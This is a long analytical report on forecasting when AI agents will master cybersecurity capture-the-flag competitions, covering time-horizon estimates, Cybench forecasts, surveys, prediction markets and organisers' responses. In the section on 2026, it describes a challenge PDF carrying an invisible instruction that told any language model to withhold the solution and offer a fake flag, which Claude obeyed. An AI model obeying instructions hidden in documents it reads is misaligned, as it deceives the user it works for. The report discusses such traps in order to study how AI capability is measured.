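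The Lyptus and AISI levels are closer to each other when compared at the same success rate and date. If b is about 0.6, AISI's 16 minutes at 80% corresponds to about 80 minutes at 50%. Lyptus's recent trend, extended back from February 2026 to September 2025, gives a little under two hours. Both studies consulted professionals about human times and allowed similar numbers of tokens, so Peters's six minutes looks like the outlier.

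### First solve time as a measure of effort

Peters used Cybench's first solve times as reference points when he estimated how long the other CTF challenges take people, so any bias in them spread to most of his longer tasks. A reader pointed out that these times come from the fastest team rather than a typical expert, and Peters agreed that this could be a major reason for his short horizons.

The more teams enter, the further the first solve time falls below a typical team's time. Suppose a typical team would need four hours for a challenge, and one team in six would need less than half of that. If team times follow a lognormal distribution, the fastest of 100 such teams would finish in about 44 minutes and the fastest of 1,000 in about 26, a 40% drop for the same challenge.

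Elapsed time can understate the effort a challenge takes when teammates work on it together, since five people working for 44 minutes put in up to 3.7 hours between them. It can also overstate the effort, because a team may leave a hard challenge for ten hours before starting on it.

These errors seem to stretch the scale at both ends. The unsigned summary gives Lyptus's range for Cybench as 37 minutes to 6.3 hours, while first solve times range from 2 minutes to 25 hours. We would expect this difference if elite teams solve the easy challenges far faster than an ordinary professional and the 25 hours for the hardest one include a lot of time spent on other things.

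A stretched scale of human times distorts the doubling time of models' horizons as well as their level. If every human time were too short by the same factor, each model's horizon would shrink by that factor and the doubling time wouldn't change. But Cybench's easiest and hardest tasks are 9.5 doublings apart in first solve times and only 3.4 in the Lyptus range. If models took two years to progress from the easiest task to the hardest, horizons would double every 2.5 months on the first scale and about every seven months on the second. A forecaster therefore can't assume that studies with different human times will find the same doubling time.

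*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), Palisade's study of AI agents in live events, compared the agents at Cyber Apocalypse with the top 1% of human teams. That group includes dozens of strong teams, so its times depend less on one exceptional performance than a first-solve time does, though they still include waiting. Palisade chose Cyber Apocalypse because the agents had failed many of its challenges. At AI vs. Humans, the best agents solved 19 of 20 challenges, which left too few failures to estimate a time horizon.

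*BRIDGE* instead infers human times from models' results, so nobody has to time people on each new task. It gives a doubling time of about six months, close to the estimates from human studies. The method would take little work to apply to old CTF challenges, but it assumes that whatever is hard for models takes people a long time. If people could solve a puzzle in five minutes but models couldn't solve it, the method would greatly overestimate the human time. Forecasters are especially interested in such puzzles because they may be among the last that AI systems solve.

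### AI 2027's hacking horizon

AI 2027's security forecast, which Romeo Dean wrote in April 2025, combines a Cybench forecast with a time horizon. It covers the best model inside the leading US company, whether released or not. Like the AI Digest question, it allows ten attempts at each task and requires that computing cost no more than human wages, a condition called cost parity. The model also learns after each attempt whether it was right.

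| December | Cybench forecast | Hacking horizon forecast | Cybench scores so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes | 35% |
| 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | 82% |
| 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | 100% of 35 tasks by April; 97.0% of all 40 with ten attempts by August |

The 80% forecast for the end of 2025 was far closer than the 66% that Pimpale and colleagues had predicted two months earlier, but it was probably still a little low, because the 82% score is for single attempts by a released model. Applying cost parity could have lowered that score, but the published results don't compare costs with wages. The forecast for 2026 has come true early if the five tasks that Anthropic left out don't count. If they do count, it was one task short in August.

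A logistic curve through 40% and 80% gives 96% for December 2026, so the 100% figure must include some rounding or judgement. This difference has little effect on the score but matters more for the next step, because the hacking horizon depends on a model solving even the hardest challenge.

Dean defines the hacking horizon as the length of time T for which an AI can do half of the hacking tasks that would take a top five-person team T. Cybench measures CTF challenges, so he needs a way to convert one into the other. He does it in three steps:

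1. A model that scores 100% on Cybench can solve challenges with first solve times of up to 25 hours.
2. CTF challenges are better specified than most hacking, so solving all of those at a given length corresponds to succeeding at half of all hacking tasks of that length.
3. CTF challenges are also known to have a solution. On a real target, a team might have to try about five equally slow approaches before one worked, so he divides by five, and 25 hours becomes five.

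The 25 hours in step 1 come from a single challenge and have all the biases of first solve times. If the hardest Cybench task takes an expert 6.3 hours, as the summary of the Lyptus study indicates, the same division gives a horizon of about 75 minutes. Models also don't solve challenges strictly in order of human time, so a score of 80% doesn't show the longest challenge a model can solve reliably.

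Real hacking is harder than a CTF, but the discount from 100% to 50% in step 2 is a judgement without data behind it. The right discount could be much larger for well-defended targets and close to zero for neglected ones.

The division by five is the hardest step to defend. If a real task takes a team 25 hours because it tries five approaches of five hours each, those 25 hours already include the four failures. Each approach also takes less time than the 25-hour challenge the model can supposedly solve, so the model's horizon could be 25 hours without any division. Dividing makes sense as a rough allowance for other difficulties, such as recognising that an approach has failed when no flag confirms success, but then five is arbitrary.

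The intermediate forecasts roughly follow the same method. Cybench's first solve times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the easiest 40% of tasks have times of up to about 28 minutes and the easiest 80% up to about 6.6 hours. Dividing these limits by five gives 6 and 80 minutes, compared with 10 and 50 in the forecast. From 2024 to 2026, the forecast horizon doubles about every five months, close to the rate that Peters, Lyptus and AISI later measured for recent models.

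Nobody has measured the hacking horizon, because that would require timing a top five-person team on a representative sample of real hacking tasks. The Lyptus results allow only a loose comparison. The forecast horizon for February 2026, interpolated between the two Decembers, was about 67 minutes for a team of five. If five people worked five times as fast as one expert, which they rarely do, Lyptus's 3.2 hours would take them 38 minutes and its 10.5 hours would take them 126 minutes. The forecast falls between the two, but Lyptus's tasks were bounded puzzles and known bugs, which are easier to specify than the average hacking job.

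After December 2026, Dean stops basing the horizon in AI 2027 on Cybench and ties it to the scenario's assumption that AI systems will greatly speed up AI research. The horizon then rises from 5 hours to 200,000 hours by December 2027. That is more than 15 doublings in a year, compared with two or three a year in the period that Cybench covers.

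## Expert surveys and prediction markets, and how they did

Fitted curves and time horizons rely on past test results, but human forecasters can also consider things that no test has measured, such as a company's plans for its next model. The AI Digest survey is the best-documented trial of human judgement on a CTF benchmark. Its median respondent expected the best Cybench score at the end of 2025 to be 62%, but it was 82%.

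### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project collected forecasts from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. They recruited mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and 421 people took part. Every question was optional, and 345 people answered the one on Cybench.

Epoch AI describes a fairly junior group of respondents with strong views about AI. Of these, 73% reported professional or academic experience in the field, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Their Cybench forecasts were too cautious, although one would expect people with these views to overestimate the pace of progress.

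| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast gain as a share of the actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

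Respondents did worst on Cybench, where they expected little more than half of the actual gain. The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was below 24% among people who answered before the announcement and above the eventual result among those who answered afterwards, so the two errors roughly cancelled out.

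Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On Cybench, 130 people gave a valid range, and 70% of those ranges included the outcome, 82%, so most of these people thought it was possible even if their central guess was lower. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, very close to the intended 80%.

### Why the Cybench forecasts were too low

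Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' written explanations and suggested two causes. Some respondents stressed how hard the tasks were and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Many also expected developers to withhold high scores, which would look like evidence of dangerous hacking ability and invite scrutiny.

This is weak evidence. Few respondents wrote explanations, and those who did may not be typical. Epoch AI already knew the outcome, presents the causes as a guess, and doesn't compare the forecasts of people who gave these reasons with everyone else's. A better test would have readers sort the explanations by reason without seeing the forecasts, then compare the median forecast for each reason.

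Better extrapolation would probably have helped only a little. The curve that Pimpale and colleagues published just after the survey closed gave 66%, four points above the survey median. On SWE-bench Verified, where some respondents argued from the usual shape of benchmark trends, the median forecast was seven points too high.

The expectation of secrecy was partly right. OpenAI reported o3's results on its own collection of CTF challenges, and by May 2025 nobody had published a Cybench score for the model. But the question was about the best published score, so one developer willing to publish was enough to raise it. If four developers had models that could reach 80%, and each independently had a 50% chance of staying silent, all four would stay silent only about 6% of the time. Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity risk rating, which is hard to reconcile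 with a general belief that companies would hide such abilities.

A mistake in the survey materials may explain more of the error than either cause. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They later acknowledged that they had missed a score of 45% for OpenAI's o1, from the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. In log-odds, the median respondent expected a rise of 1.11 during 2025:

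ln(0.62 ÷ 0.38) − ln(0.35 ÷ 0.65) = 0.49 + 0.62 = 1.11.

The same rise from 45% gives 71%, which would have cut the error from 20 points to 11. This assumes that respondents started from the figure they saw and added the progress they expected.

The missing score also matters for Pimpale and colleagues' fitted curve. From 45% to 82%, the log-odds rose by about 1.7 in a year, the same pace as in their forecast. If the institute's test was comparable to Anthropic's, the forecast was wrong almost entirely because it started too low, and progress in 2025 was no faster than they expected.

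### Whether expecting human-level AI sooner helped

Epoch AI compared respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. Across the five benchmarks, the early group scored −0.014 on average and the later group +0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny. If the two groups forecast equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

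That comparison doesn't separate Cybench from the other benchmarks. People with early dates tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, which would have helped them on Cybench and hurt them on SWE-bench Verified. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes this pattern among its own staff. Three staff members who made their names public came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, and did particularly well on Cybench. One did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected too much progress.

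Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third overall. In a Planned Obsolescence review of her forecasts, she writes that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. A habit of guessing high would also have produced a close forecast on Cybench, so a close forecast there alone is poor evidence that someone understood AI hacking.

### Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus opened its copy of the Cybench question on 4 December 2024. An early version of the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* page shows an estimate of 62.3% from three forecasters, which had moved almost ten points in a week. By February 2025 at the latest, the question had eight forecasters and a median of 70.3%, with the middle half of the forecast between 59% and 80%. The median was 12 points too low, but closer than the survey's forecast. Eight people are too few to show that Metaculus forecasters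 were more skilled, and some of them may also have answered the survey.

In July 2026, Metaculus displayed an estimate of 82.6% from nine forecasters, close to the 82% score that Anthropic had published in November 2025. The estimate has no date, and the question stayed open until the end of December, so anyone who updated a forecast in the last weeks could have copied the published score. The estimate had risen by 12 points while the number of forecasters grew by only one, so some of the original eight had probably revised their answers. To credit the forecasters with predicting the score, one would need to score their daily estimates from before it was published.

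Traders on Manifold's play-money market also had results to work from. After Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, one trader used the model's reported score to argue that the answer would be at least 30 tasks.

The cash version of the market is a fairer test of foresight because it closed on 13 February 2025, nine months before the deciding score. Its seven traders on Manifold gave the correct range, 75% to 85%, a 20% chance, and their median forecast was a score of about 81%. That median was close to the outcome, but Manifold traders also leaned high in *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, a market on RE-Bench that closed the same day. They put a 59% chance on a score of 1.2 or more, and the outcome was 1.13.

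### Scoring a forecast over ranges

A forecaster who spreads probability over several ranges is neither simply right nor wrong. The logarithmic score uses only the probability p that the forecaster gave to the range that occurred:

log score = ln p.

A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse ones score further below it. The ranked probability score also takes account of how far the rest of the probability was from the outcome. With the six Cybench ranges in order from lowest to highest, it is

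RPS = (F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + … + (F₅ − O₅)².

Here Fₖ is the total probability given to the lowest k ranges, and Oₖ is 1 if the outcome fell in one of them and 0 if it didn't. The sixth term is always zero, so the formula leaves it out. Lower scores are better.

The traders' totals were 0.12, 0.21, 0.38, 0.58 and 0.81. The outcome fell in the fourth range, so the values of O are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The score is

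0.0144 + 0.0441 + 0.1444 + 0.1764 + 0.0361 = 0.415.

The table compares this with an equal chance for every range and with an invented forecast from someone who expected slower progress.

| Best score on Cybench | Manifold traders | Equal chances | Slower progress (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.5% or less | 12% | 16.7% | 15% |
| 50% to 60% | 9% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 62.5% to 72.5% | 17% | 16.7% | 30% |
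| 75% to 85% (the outcome) | 20% | 16.7% | 20% |
| 87.5% to 97.5% | 23% | 16.7% | 8% |
| 100% | 19% | 16.7% | 2% |
| Log score | −1.61 | −1.79 | −1.61 |
| Ranked probability score | 0.415 | 0.528 | 0.683 |

The traders did only slightly better than a forecast that gave every range an equal chance. The invented forecast has the same log score as theirs, because it also gave the correct range 20%. Its ranked probability score is much worse, because it put 70% of its probability below the outcome. The ranked probability score is usually more informative for benchmark scores, because when the answer is 82%, it penalizes a forecast of 50% more than a forecast of 90%.

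Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. But one question can't show who is skilled, since a good forecaster will sometimes give a low probability to what actually happens. In *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament*, Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck (2023) review 18 months of running a prediction platform for cybersecurity. They add that judging a forecast depends on how hard the question was and what the forecast is compared with.

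### Forecasts made in 2026

A search in October 2026 found no public forecast question on whether an AI system will win the DEF CON CTF or any other top event. Small markets are easy to miss, so one may exist.

The closest prediction-market question about a contest is Manifold's *Will a team consisting primarily of ML models complete MIT Mystery Hunt*, which covers a large annual puzzle competition rather than a security one and has a deadline of 2030. The last recorded price, with 30 traders, implied a 30% chance. The models must supply at least 80% of the non-trivial answers, and up to five people can enter data and handle anything in person. A question about the DEF CON final could use a similar rule.

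AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, on progress during 2026, which closed on 25 January. The announcement lists benchmark scores, revenues, "uplift" (the help that people get from AI) and public opinion as subjects, but doesn't confirm that the survey included a CTF question. If it reused Cybench, forecasters soon had little left to predict, because Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90% on that benchmark in February.

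The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) and members of the public. In the survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel forecast the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI, rather than hacking ability. Those losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert expected $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. These figures depend on fraud, policing and how many victims come forward, so they are almost no help in predicting when agents will solve hard CTF challenges.

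A forecast of METR's time horizon for software tasks comes closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's expectations for the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model's horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon nearly reached those year-end forecasts. The institute's earlier report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, also found that benchmark results were exceeding most panel members' near-term expectations.

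Security specialists have also made forecasts, but about harm from AI rather than its performance on capture-the-flag challenges. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) includes a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters on the risk that AI will help attackers build self-spreading, data-destroying programs.

### What judgement can add to a curve

A curve can't predict whether a company will release a new model the week before a deadline or the week after. Governments may also delay releases. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. How much release timing matters depends on the question's wording, since a company can publish scores for a model it keeps from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

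Some survey respondents wrongly expected scores to go unreported in 2025. A similar prediction is more plausible now because Anthropic may stop reporting CTF benchmarks. A question about the best published score could then resolve to an old figure even if models keep improving.

Organisers can redesign an event in response to AI. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, OtterSec, a security company that sponsors competitions, promises $100,000 to keep CTFs competitive and says it has become more selective about sponsoring Jeopardy events. If organisers switch to formats that suit agents less well, forecasts based on trends from older events will overestimate how well agents do. Forecasters can learn of such plans months in advance from organisers' announcements.

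One way to combine the two is to use the curve for ability and judgement for everything else. For a question about whether a published score will pass some threshold,

P(yes) = P(a model can pass it by the deadline) × P(someone publishes a qualifying score, if a model can).

If the curve gives 80% for ability and the forecaster thinks publication is 90% likely, the forecast is 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%. A curve fitted to published scores already reflects the usual delays and omissions, so to avoid counting them twice, the publication estimate should cover only changes in what developers publish.

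Cotra made a smaller adjustment of this kind in her forecasts for 2026. She extended the trend in Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks and found that it implied a score of about 85% on the original FrontierMath problems. She lowered her forecast to around 80% because she expected progress to slow as scores approached the maximum.

A simpler method is to convert the curve's prediction and the crowd's median to log-odds, take the mean and convert back. For Cybench at the end of 2025, averaging 66% from Pimpale and colleagues with 62% from the survey gives 64%, which was 18 points too low. Averaging helps most when one forecast is too high and the other too low, but both of these were too low. AI 2027 forecast 80% in April 2025, so including it would have raised the average to about 70%.

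The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, so there is little reason to rely on only one kind of forecaster. Experts are also hard to recruit, because few people know both AI development and the relevant area of risk, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report that also describes formal expert surveys as costly and slow.

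Organisers of a new CTF survey could easily correct some of the problems of 2024. They could check the latest score with several testers before opening the survey, show respondents a fitted curve, and ask anyone whose forecast departs from it to explain why. They could also ask separately what models will be able to do and what developers will publish. The answers would show whether a respondent who gave a low forecast doubted the models or expected developers not to publish their results.

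## Forecasting the challenges that remain

Cybench has had the same 40 tasks since 2024, so forecasters knew which tasks models would have to solve. Organisers of live events write new challenges every year. In 2026 some of them also tested their drafts against current models, dropped the ones that models solved and changed their rules on AI. Forecasting when AI systems will solve every challenge at such an event therefore requires predicting organisers' decisions as well as models' capabilities.

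### How organisers responded in 2026

AI models may soon solve a challenge that defeats them now. *Chain of Thought F***s everybody* (Apvrille and Cauquil, 2026) describes Rogue Wave, a beginners' challenge that Apvrille wrote in December 2025 for the Ph0wn competition the following March. Its PDF contained an invisible request that any language model withhold the solution and offer a fake flag instead. Claude complied, but by January the organisers doubted that the trick would last until March, and they dropped the challenge. When they tested it again in the spring, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own still withheld the flag, but the same model in an agent scaffold found it in 20 minutes, and Sonnet 4.6 took four minutes.

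RITSEC, a university event, banned the use of language models to solve challenges and tried to enforce the ban online. sylvie, who led the challenge writing, designed several puzzles that would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes and a model almost no time, so that suspiciously fast solves would stand out. Organisers asked the teams behind those solves to explain their solutions. Most offenders revealed themselves by submitting plausible flags that a model had made up. The organisers disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams, even though they looked closely only at the top of the scoreboard.

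Other events tried different measures, many of which Macaulay and colleagues reviewed in July 2026.

| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised finals without AI | The UK team's final used locked-down laptops that could not copy and paste | Does nothing for online qualifiers |
| A separate board for people | KalmarCTF; the "Old Fashioned" division at UMassCTF (2026) | KalmarCTF's board had no prizes, so teams had little reason to enter it |
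| Declared AI use | The DEF CON qualifier let teams declare no AI, low AI or human-led AI | Depends on honesty |
| Traps for agents | Silly CTF supplied a flag with a warning that anyone submitting it would be banned | Stops working once players know about it |
| Contests for agents alone | AI Village's *HalCTF*, at DEF CON in August | Measures agents, not people |

Even at the supervised UK final, one competitor reached an AI feature through a search page before network monitoring exposed it. LakeCTF restricted AI use more than most open events. *The no-LLM policy* prohibits even automatic code completion. One of LakeCTF's founders told EPFL, the Swiss university that hosts the event, that players had reacted surprisingly well.

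OtterSec wants to change the competition format. Its $100,000 fund is for events that measure how well each team does relative to the others, because a Jeopardy challenge gives every team that solves it the same result. In one trial, teams reverse-engineered a shooting game and its network protocol, then wrote bots to beat one another. OtterSec admits that nobody knows how to design similar contests for cryptography, web or binary exploitation. It also criticises the existing alternatives, because attack-defence events need several people and a lot of preparation, and contests that add up points over time put teams that start late at a disadvantage. As a stopgap, KalmarCTF and LakeCTF made hard challenges worth far more than easy ones, so that one challenge solved by a person could decide the event.

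These changes limit what forecasters can observe. If the best events ban AI, nobody will publish an official score for an agent there. If an event scores teams against one another, forecasters can't predict when an agent will solve the whole board, because there is no board of challenges to complete.

### Whether open CTFs still measure skill

*The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player whose team regularly finished in the top ten at leading events until the end of 2025, argues that open online scoreboards no longer measure human skill. After Claude Opus 4.5 came out, a team could run an agent on every challenge for an hour, then work only on those it hadn't solved. The essay adds that GPT-5.5 can solve some of Hack The Box's hardest memory-corruption challenges from a single prompt, so results depend on how much computing power a team can buy.

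RITSEC's records support part of this. Of the 50 highest-ranked teams on CTFtime, 36 entered the event, and its organisers disqualified 28 of those 36. This is strong evidence that leading teams rely on models even where the rules forbid it, but it doesn't show how those teams would have done without the models.

The evidence on the other side mostly concerns complete boards. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* presents NeuroGrid, where a human-only team completed the board and no AI team did, as a sign of a ceiling on AI. But in the same report, AI teams solved hard challenges at 2.97 times the human-only rate. Georgia Tech reports that the human team Blue Water won the 2026 DEF CON final. Blue Water was not really a team without AI, since one of its members had brought a tool to the 2025 final that Georgia Tech says completed a challenge in record time.

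Both sides can be right. *The CTF scene is dead* concedes that AI can't solve everything at DEF CON, but argues that few players ever reach such finals. If one elite team solves every challenge, we still learn little about whether the ranking of several hundred other teams reflects their skill.

Nearly everyone in this dispute has something at stake. Experienced players lose standing when agents can do what took the players years to learn. OtterSec sponsors competitions and offers software for running them. Hack The Box sells training for people and for AI agents, so it benefits from a finding that companies need both. The counts of solves and disqualifications deserve more weight than the conclusions these parties draw from them.

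### Reasons to expect the rest soon

Teams can still spend much more. According to Macaulay and colleagues, one team reportedly used about $8,000 of model credits at a European event in October 2025, and AISI's tests suggest that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones did. But spending more helps only where a model has some chance of finding the right approach. A model that never recognises the weakness will use the extra tokens on more wrong guesses.

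Parallel attempts can replace some of the help that people gave at NeuroGrid. Include Security describes a consistently fast system that used a small model for the easiest challenges and Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting for the hardest. When an agent got stuck, a coordinating model restarted it with what the other agents had found.

Different agents tend to fail on the same kinds of challenge. Shapira reports on *Autonomous LLM Agents and CTFs*, which tested several agent designs on 30 new web challenges. The strongest designs each solved 19 and failed on many of the same vulnerability classes. The planner identified the right weakness in 23 challenges, but the attack then failed in four of them. No design recognised the weakness in the other seven, so running more copies of the same agents would probably not have helped. A better model might enable every copy to recognise a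 weakness that all of them had missed.

AI systems have also improved quickly on known classes of challenge. According to Macaulay and colleagues, players widely noticed a jump in January and February 2026, around when models became able to process close to a million tokens at once. An agent could then read a whole challenge, its source code and a long record of its own work. Include Security had heard that in December 2025 agents could solve the cryptography challenges at hxp, one of the harder events, by themselves. In its April article, it still judged that AI could not solve most challenges at hxp or DEF CON without help. Gains on known classes raise the average score, but solving every challenge at an event also requires solving the unfamiliar ones.

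### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Some challenges are hard to solve because they break the solver's expectations. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) describes night-owl, which presented a radio recording from a classroom quiz system. The Brazilian team looked for student numbers and answers, then had agents try combinations systematically, but neither the people nor the agents solved it. Each tone actually stood for one character rather than quiz data, and solvers had to discard everything except lowercase letters and underscores. Another team did solve it, and its method is now public. Macaulay and colleagues expect AI-resistant designs to work for only a cycle or two before models train on the solutions.

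AI can also help to solve challenges that involve physical objects. Another DEF CON challenge supplied photographs of paper strips covered in network data, which dozens of people could help to type out by hand. The strips left out an eight-character login cookie. A team member realised that the data's checksum, a number computed from every byte, could help to narrow down the missing ones. An agent then worked out a timestamp that the calculation needed, and together these steps cut about 4.3 billion possible cookies to 34,800. At Ph0wn, some 200 participants had to share the hardware, so the organisers often supplied its software or a simulator. Participants gave these to their models and adapted the resulting attacks to the real devices. Truly physical challenges remain a barrier, but organisers can't use them in an ordinary online event.

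Anthropic's agents did worse at defending networks than at separate puzzles, which supports a later forecast for when AI will take first place in attack-defence events. But the format may favour machines in some respects. OtterSec points out that teams already gain from copying rivals' exploits automatically, and that AI can speed this up.

The hardest problem for a forecaster is that organisers can select challenges for being hard for AI. If they keep only the challenges that today's models fail, those models will score badly at the event however much better they are than last year's, so a flat score from one year to the next could hide rapid progress. But organisers can only test against models that exist while they are writing, and OtterSec complains of new models arriving the day before an event and solving, from one prompt, challenges that took months of work. Organisers also can't raise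 the difficulty without limit, because people have to be able to solve the challenges too.

### Why complete boards lag behind average scores

If a system has the same chance p of solving each of 36 challenges, and the results are independent, its chance of solving all of them is p³⁶.

| Chance on each challenge | Expected solves | Chance of all 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 32.0 | 1.5% |
| 95% | 34.2 | 16% |
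| 99% | 35.6 | 70% |

To have a 50% chance of solving every challenge, an AI system needs a success rate of 98.1% on each one. Time horizons at 50% or 80% success are therefore a poor guide to when a system will solve them all.

Real challenges differ in difficulty, which lowers the chance of solving all of them for a given average success rate. Suppose a system averages 95% across 36 challenges, with a 99% chance of solving each of 30 and a 75% chance of solving each of the other six. Its chance of solving all 36 is 13%, compared with 16% if it had a 95% chance on each. If it is certain to solve 34 but has a 10% chance on each of the other two, the average is still 95%, but the chance of solving all 36 is 1%.

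Shared causes of failure, by contrast, raise the chance of a complete board. A system might be well suited to an event's style, with a 99% success rate on each challenge, or badly suited, with 91%. If the two are equally likely, its average is again 95%, but its chance of a complete board is about 36%. This is because the failures cluster in events that it would not have completed anyway.

The same clustering makes repeated attempts less useful. In the example with two very hard challenges, ten independent attempts would raise the chance of solving each from 10% to 65%, and the chance of completing the board from 1% to 42%. If every attempt fails for the same reason, the chance of completing the board stays at 1%. NeuroGrid looks closer to the second case, because three of the four challenges that the best AI team missed were also missed by all 119 others.

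### A worked forecast to the end of 2027

The question is whether an AI system without human help will solve every challenge of a 36-challenge top event, during the event, by the end of 2027. These rules make it possible to settle:

- The question writer names five demanding online Jeopardy events in advance. The calculation treats each as having 36 challenges, and success at any one of them counts.
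- The system may combine several models, including unreleased ones, with any number of attempts and no cost limit. Its software must be fixed before the event opens.
- People may replace failed machines. They may not send the agents messages, choose which challenges they attempt or tell them to try again.
- The organisers' server must accept every flag before the event closes. An unranked entry counts if the organisers permit it.
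- The organisers must confirm the result, and the developers must publish full logs, by 31 January 2028.

#### The starting rate

The forecast starts from NeuroGrid in November 2025, where the best AI team solved 32 of 36 challenges (89%) with people supervising. The rules above would prohibit even the light supervision behind 0ca's entry, which captured 38 of the event's 45 flags (84%). Assuming the best team would have solved two fewer challenges without its supervisors, its score would have been 30 of 36, or 83%.

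NeuroGrid also included easy challenges, and a top event would have fewer in familiar classes. If 80% of NeuroGrid's challenges were in familiar classes, and the system solved 95% of those and 35% of the rest, its overall solve rate would be the observed 83%. At a top event split evenly between the two groups, the same rates would give 65%. Include Security judged that agents could not solve most challenges at hxp and DEF CON, which suggests that 65% is still too high. The assumed solve rate for November 2025 is therefore 50%.

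#### The projection

Depending on which starting score is right, Cybench results imply a rise of 1.7, 2.1 or 3.0 log-odds a year. Organisers will presumably cancel out some of this by writing harder challenges. Nobody has measured how much, so the forecast assumes 0.5 log-odds a year. A starting rate of 50% means log-odds of zero, and December 2027 is 25 months later. On the middle path, the log-odds would be

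(2.1 − 0.5) × 25 ÷ 12 = 3.33,

which is a success rate of 96.6%.

The last column of the table allows for unequal difficulty by assuming that the four hardest challenges account for three-quarters of the expected failures.

| Path | Net rise per year | Success rate, December 2027 | All 36, equal difficulty | All 36, unequal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.2 | 92.4% | 6% | 3% |
| Middle | 1.6 | 96.6% | 28% | 25% |
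| Fast | 2.5 | 99.5% | 82% | 82% |

Averaging the three paths with equal weight, which is another assumption, gives a 37% chance of solving every challenge at a single event in December 2027. This average accounts for the pace of progress, which affects every challenge at once, but not for other shared causes, such as a scaffold that suits an event badly.

The other four events give the system more chances, but they come earlier, when success rates are lower, and the same weaknesses would recur. The forecast assumes that they raise the probability by eight percentage points, to 45%. Somebody must also enter a system that meets the rules, at an event that allows it, and document the result. Developers have shown interest in entering, but organisers may refuse them. According to sylvie, RITSEC banned teams run by staff of Anthropic and of the Chinese developer Z.ai. The forecast therefore assumes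 a 70% chance of a qualifying attempt if a system can succeed.

| | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly effect of organisers' changes, in log-odds | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | Assumed |
| All 36 at one event in December 2027 | 19% | 37% | 63% | Calculated |
| All 36 at any of the five events | 23% | 45% | 70% | Increase assumed |
| Qualifying attempt, if a system is able | 50% | 70% | 85% | Assumed |
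| Forecast | 12% | 32% | 60% | Calculated |

The forecast is therefore about 30%, with a range of roughly 10% to 60%. The range covers a set of scenarios and is not a statistical interval. The forecast depends most on the organisers' effect, which is also the input with the least evidence. It depends somewhat less on the starting rate. Starting from 35% or 65% instead of 50% would put the chance at a single event in December 2027 at 25% or 52%, respectively.

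#### What would change the estimate

A documented run without human help at a hard online event in December 2026 would be the most useful new evidence. The slow, middle and fast paths predict about 28, 31 and 34 solves out of 36. Random variation can shift a result by about two challenges, so one event would not separate neighbouring paths, but two or three might. If the results clearly matched the fast path, the chance at a single event in December 2027 would rise from 37% to about 82%.

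Forecasts should consider which challenges models fail, as well as how many. A system that combines several models may soon complete a board if each model misses different challenges, but the forecast should be lower if they all miss the same ones. Testers could also run each new model on an event's unsolved challenges, without internet access and before the solutions can enter its training data. Quick success would mean that organisers' efforts delay AI systems by only a few months, and forecasters could then allow less than 0.5 log-odds a year for those efforts.

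Rule changes could move the estimate even if the models stay the same. The estimate should fall if the named events ban autonomous entries, move on site or adopt relative scoring, and rise if organisers give agents a separate, unranked board with the same challenges.
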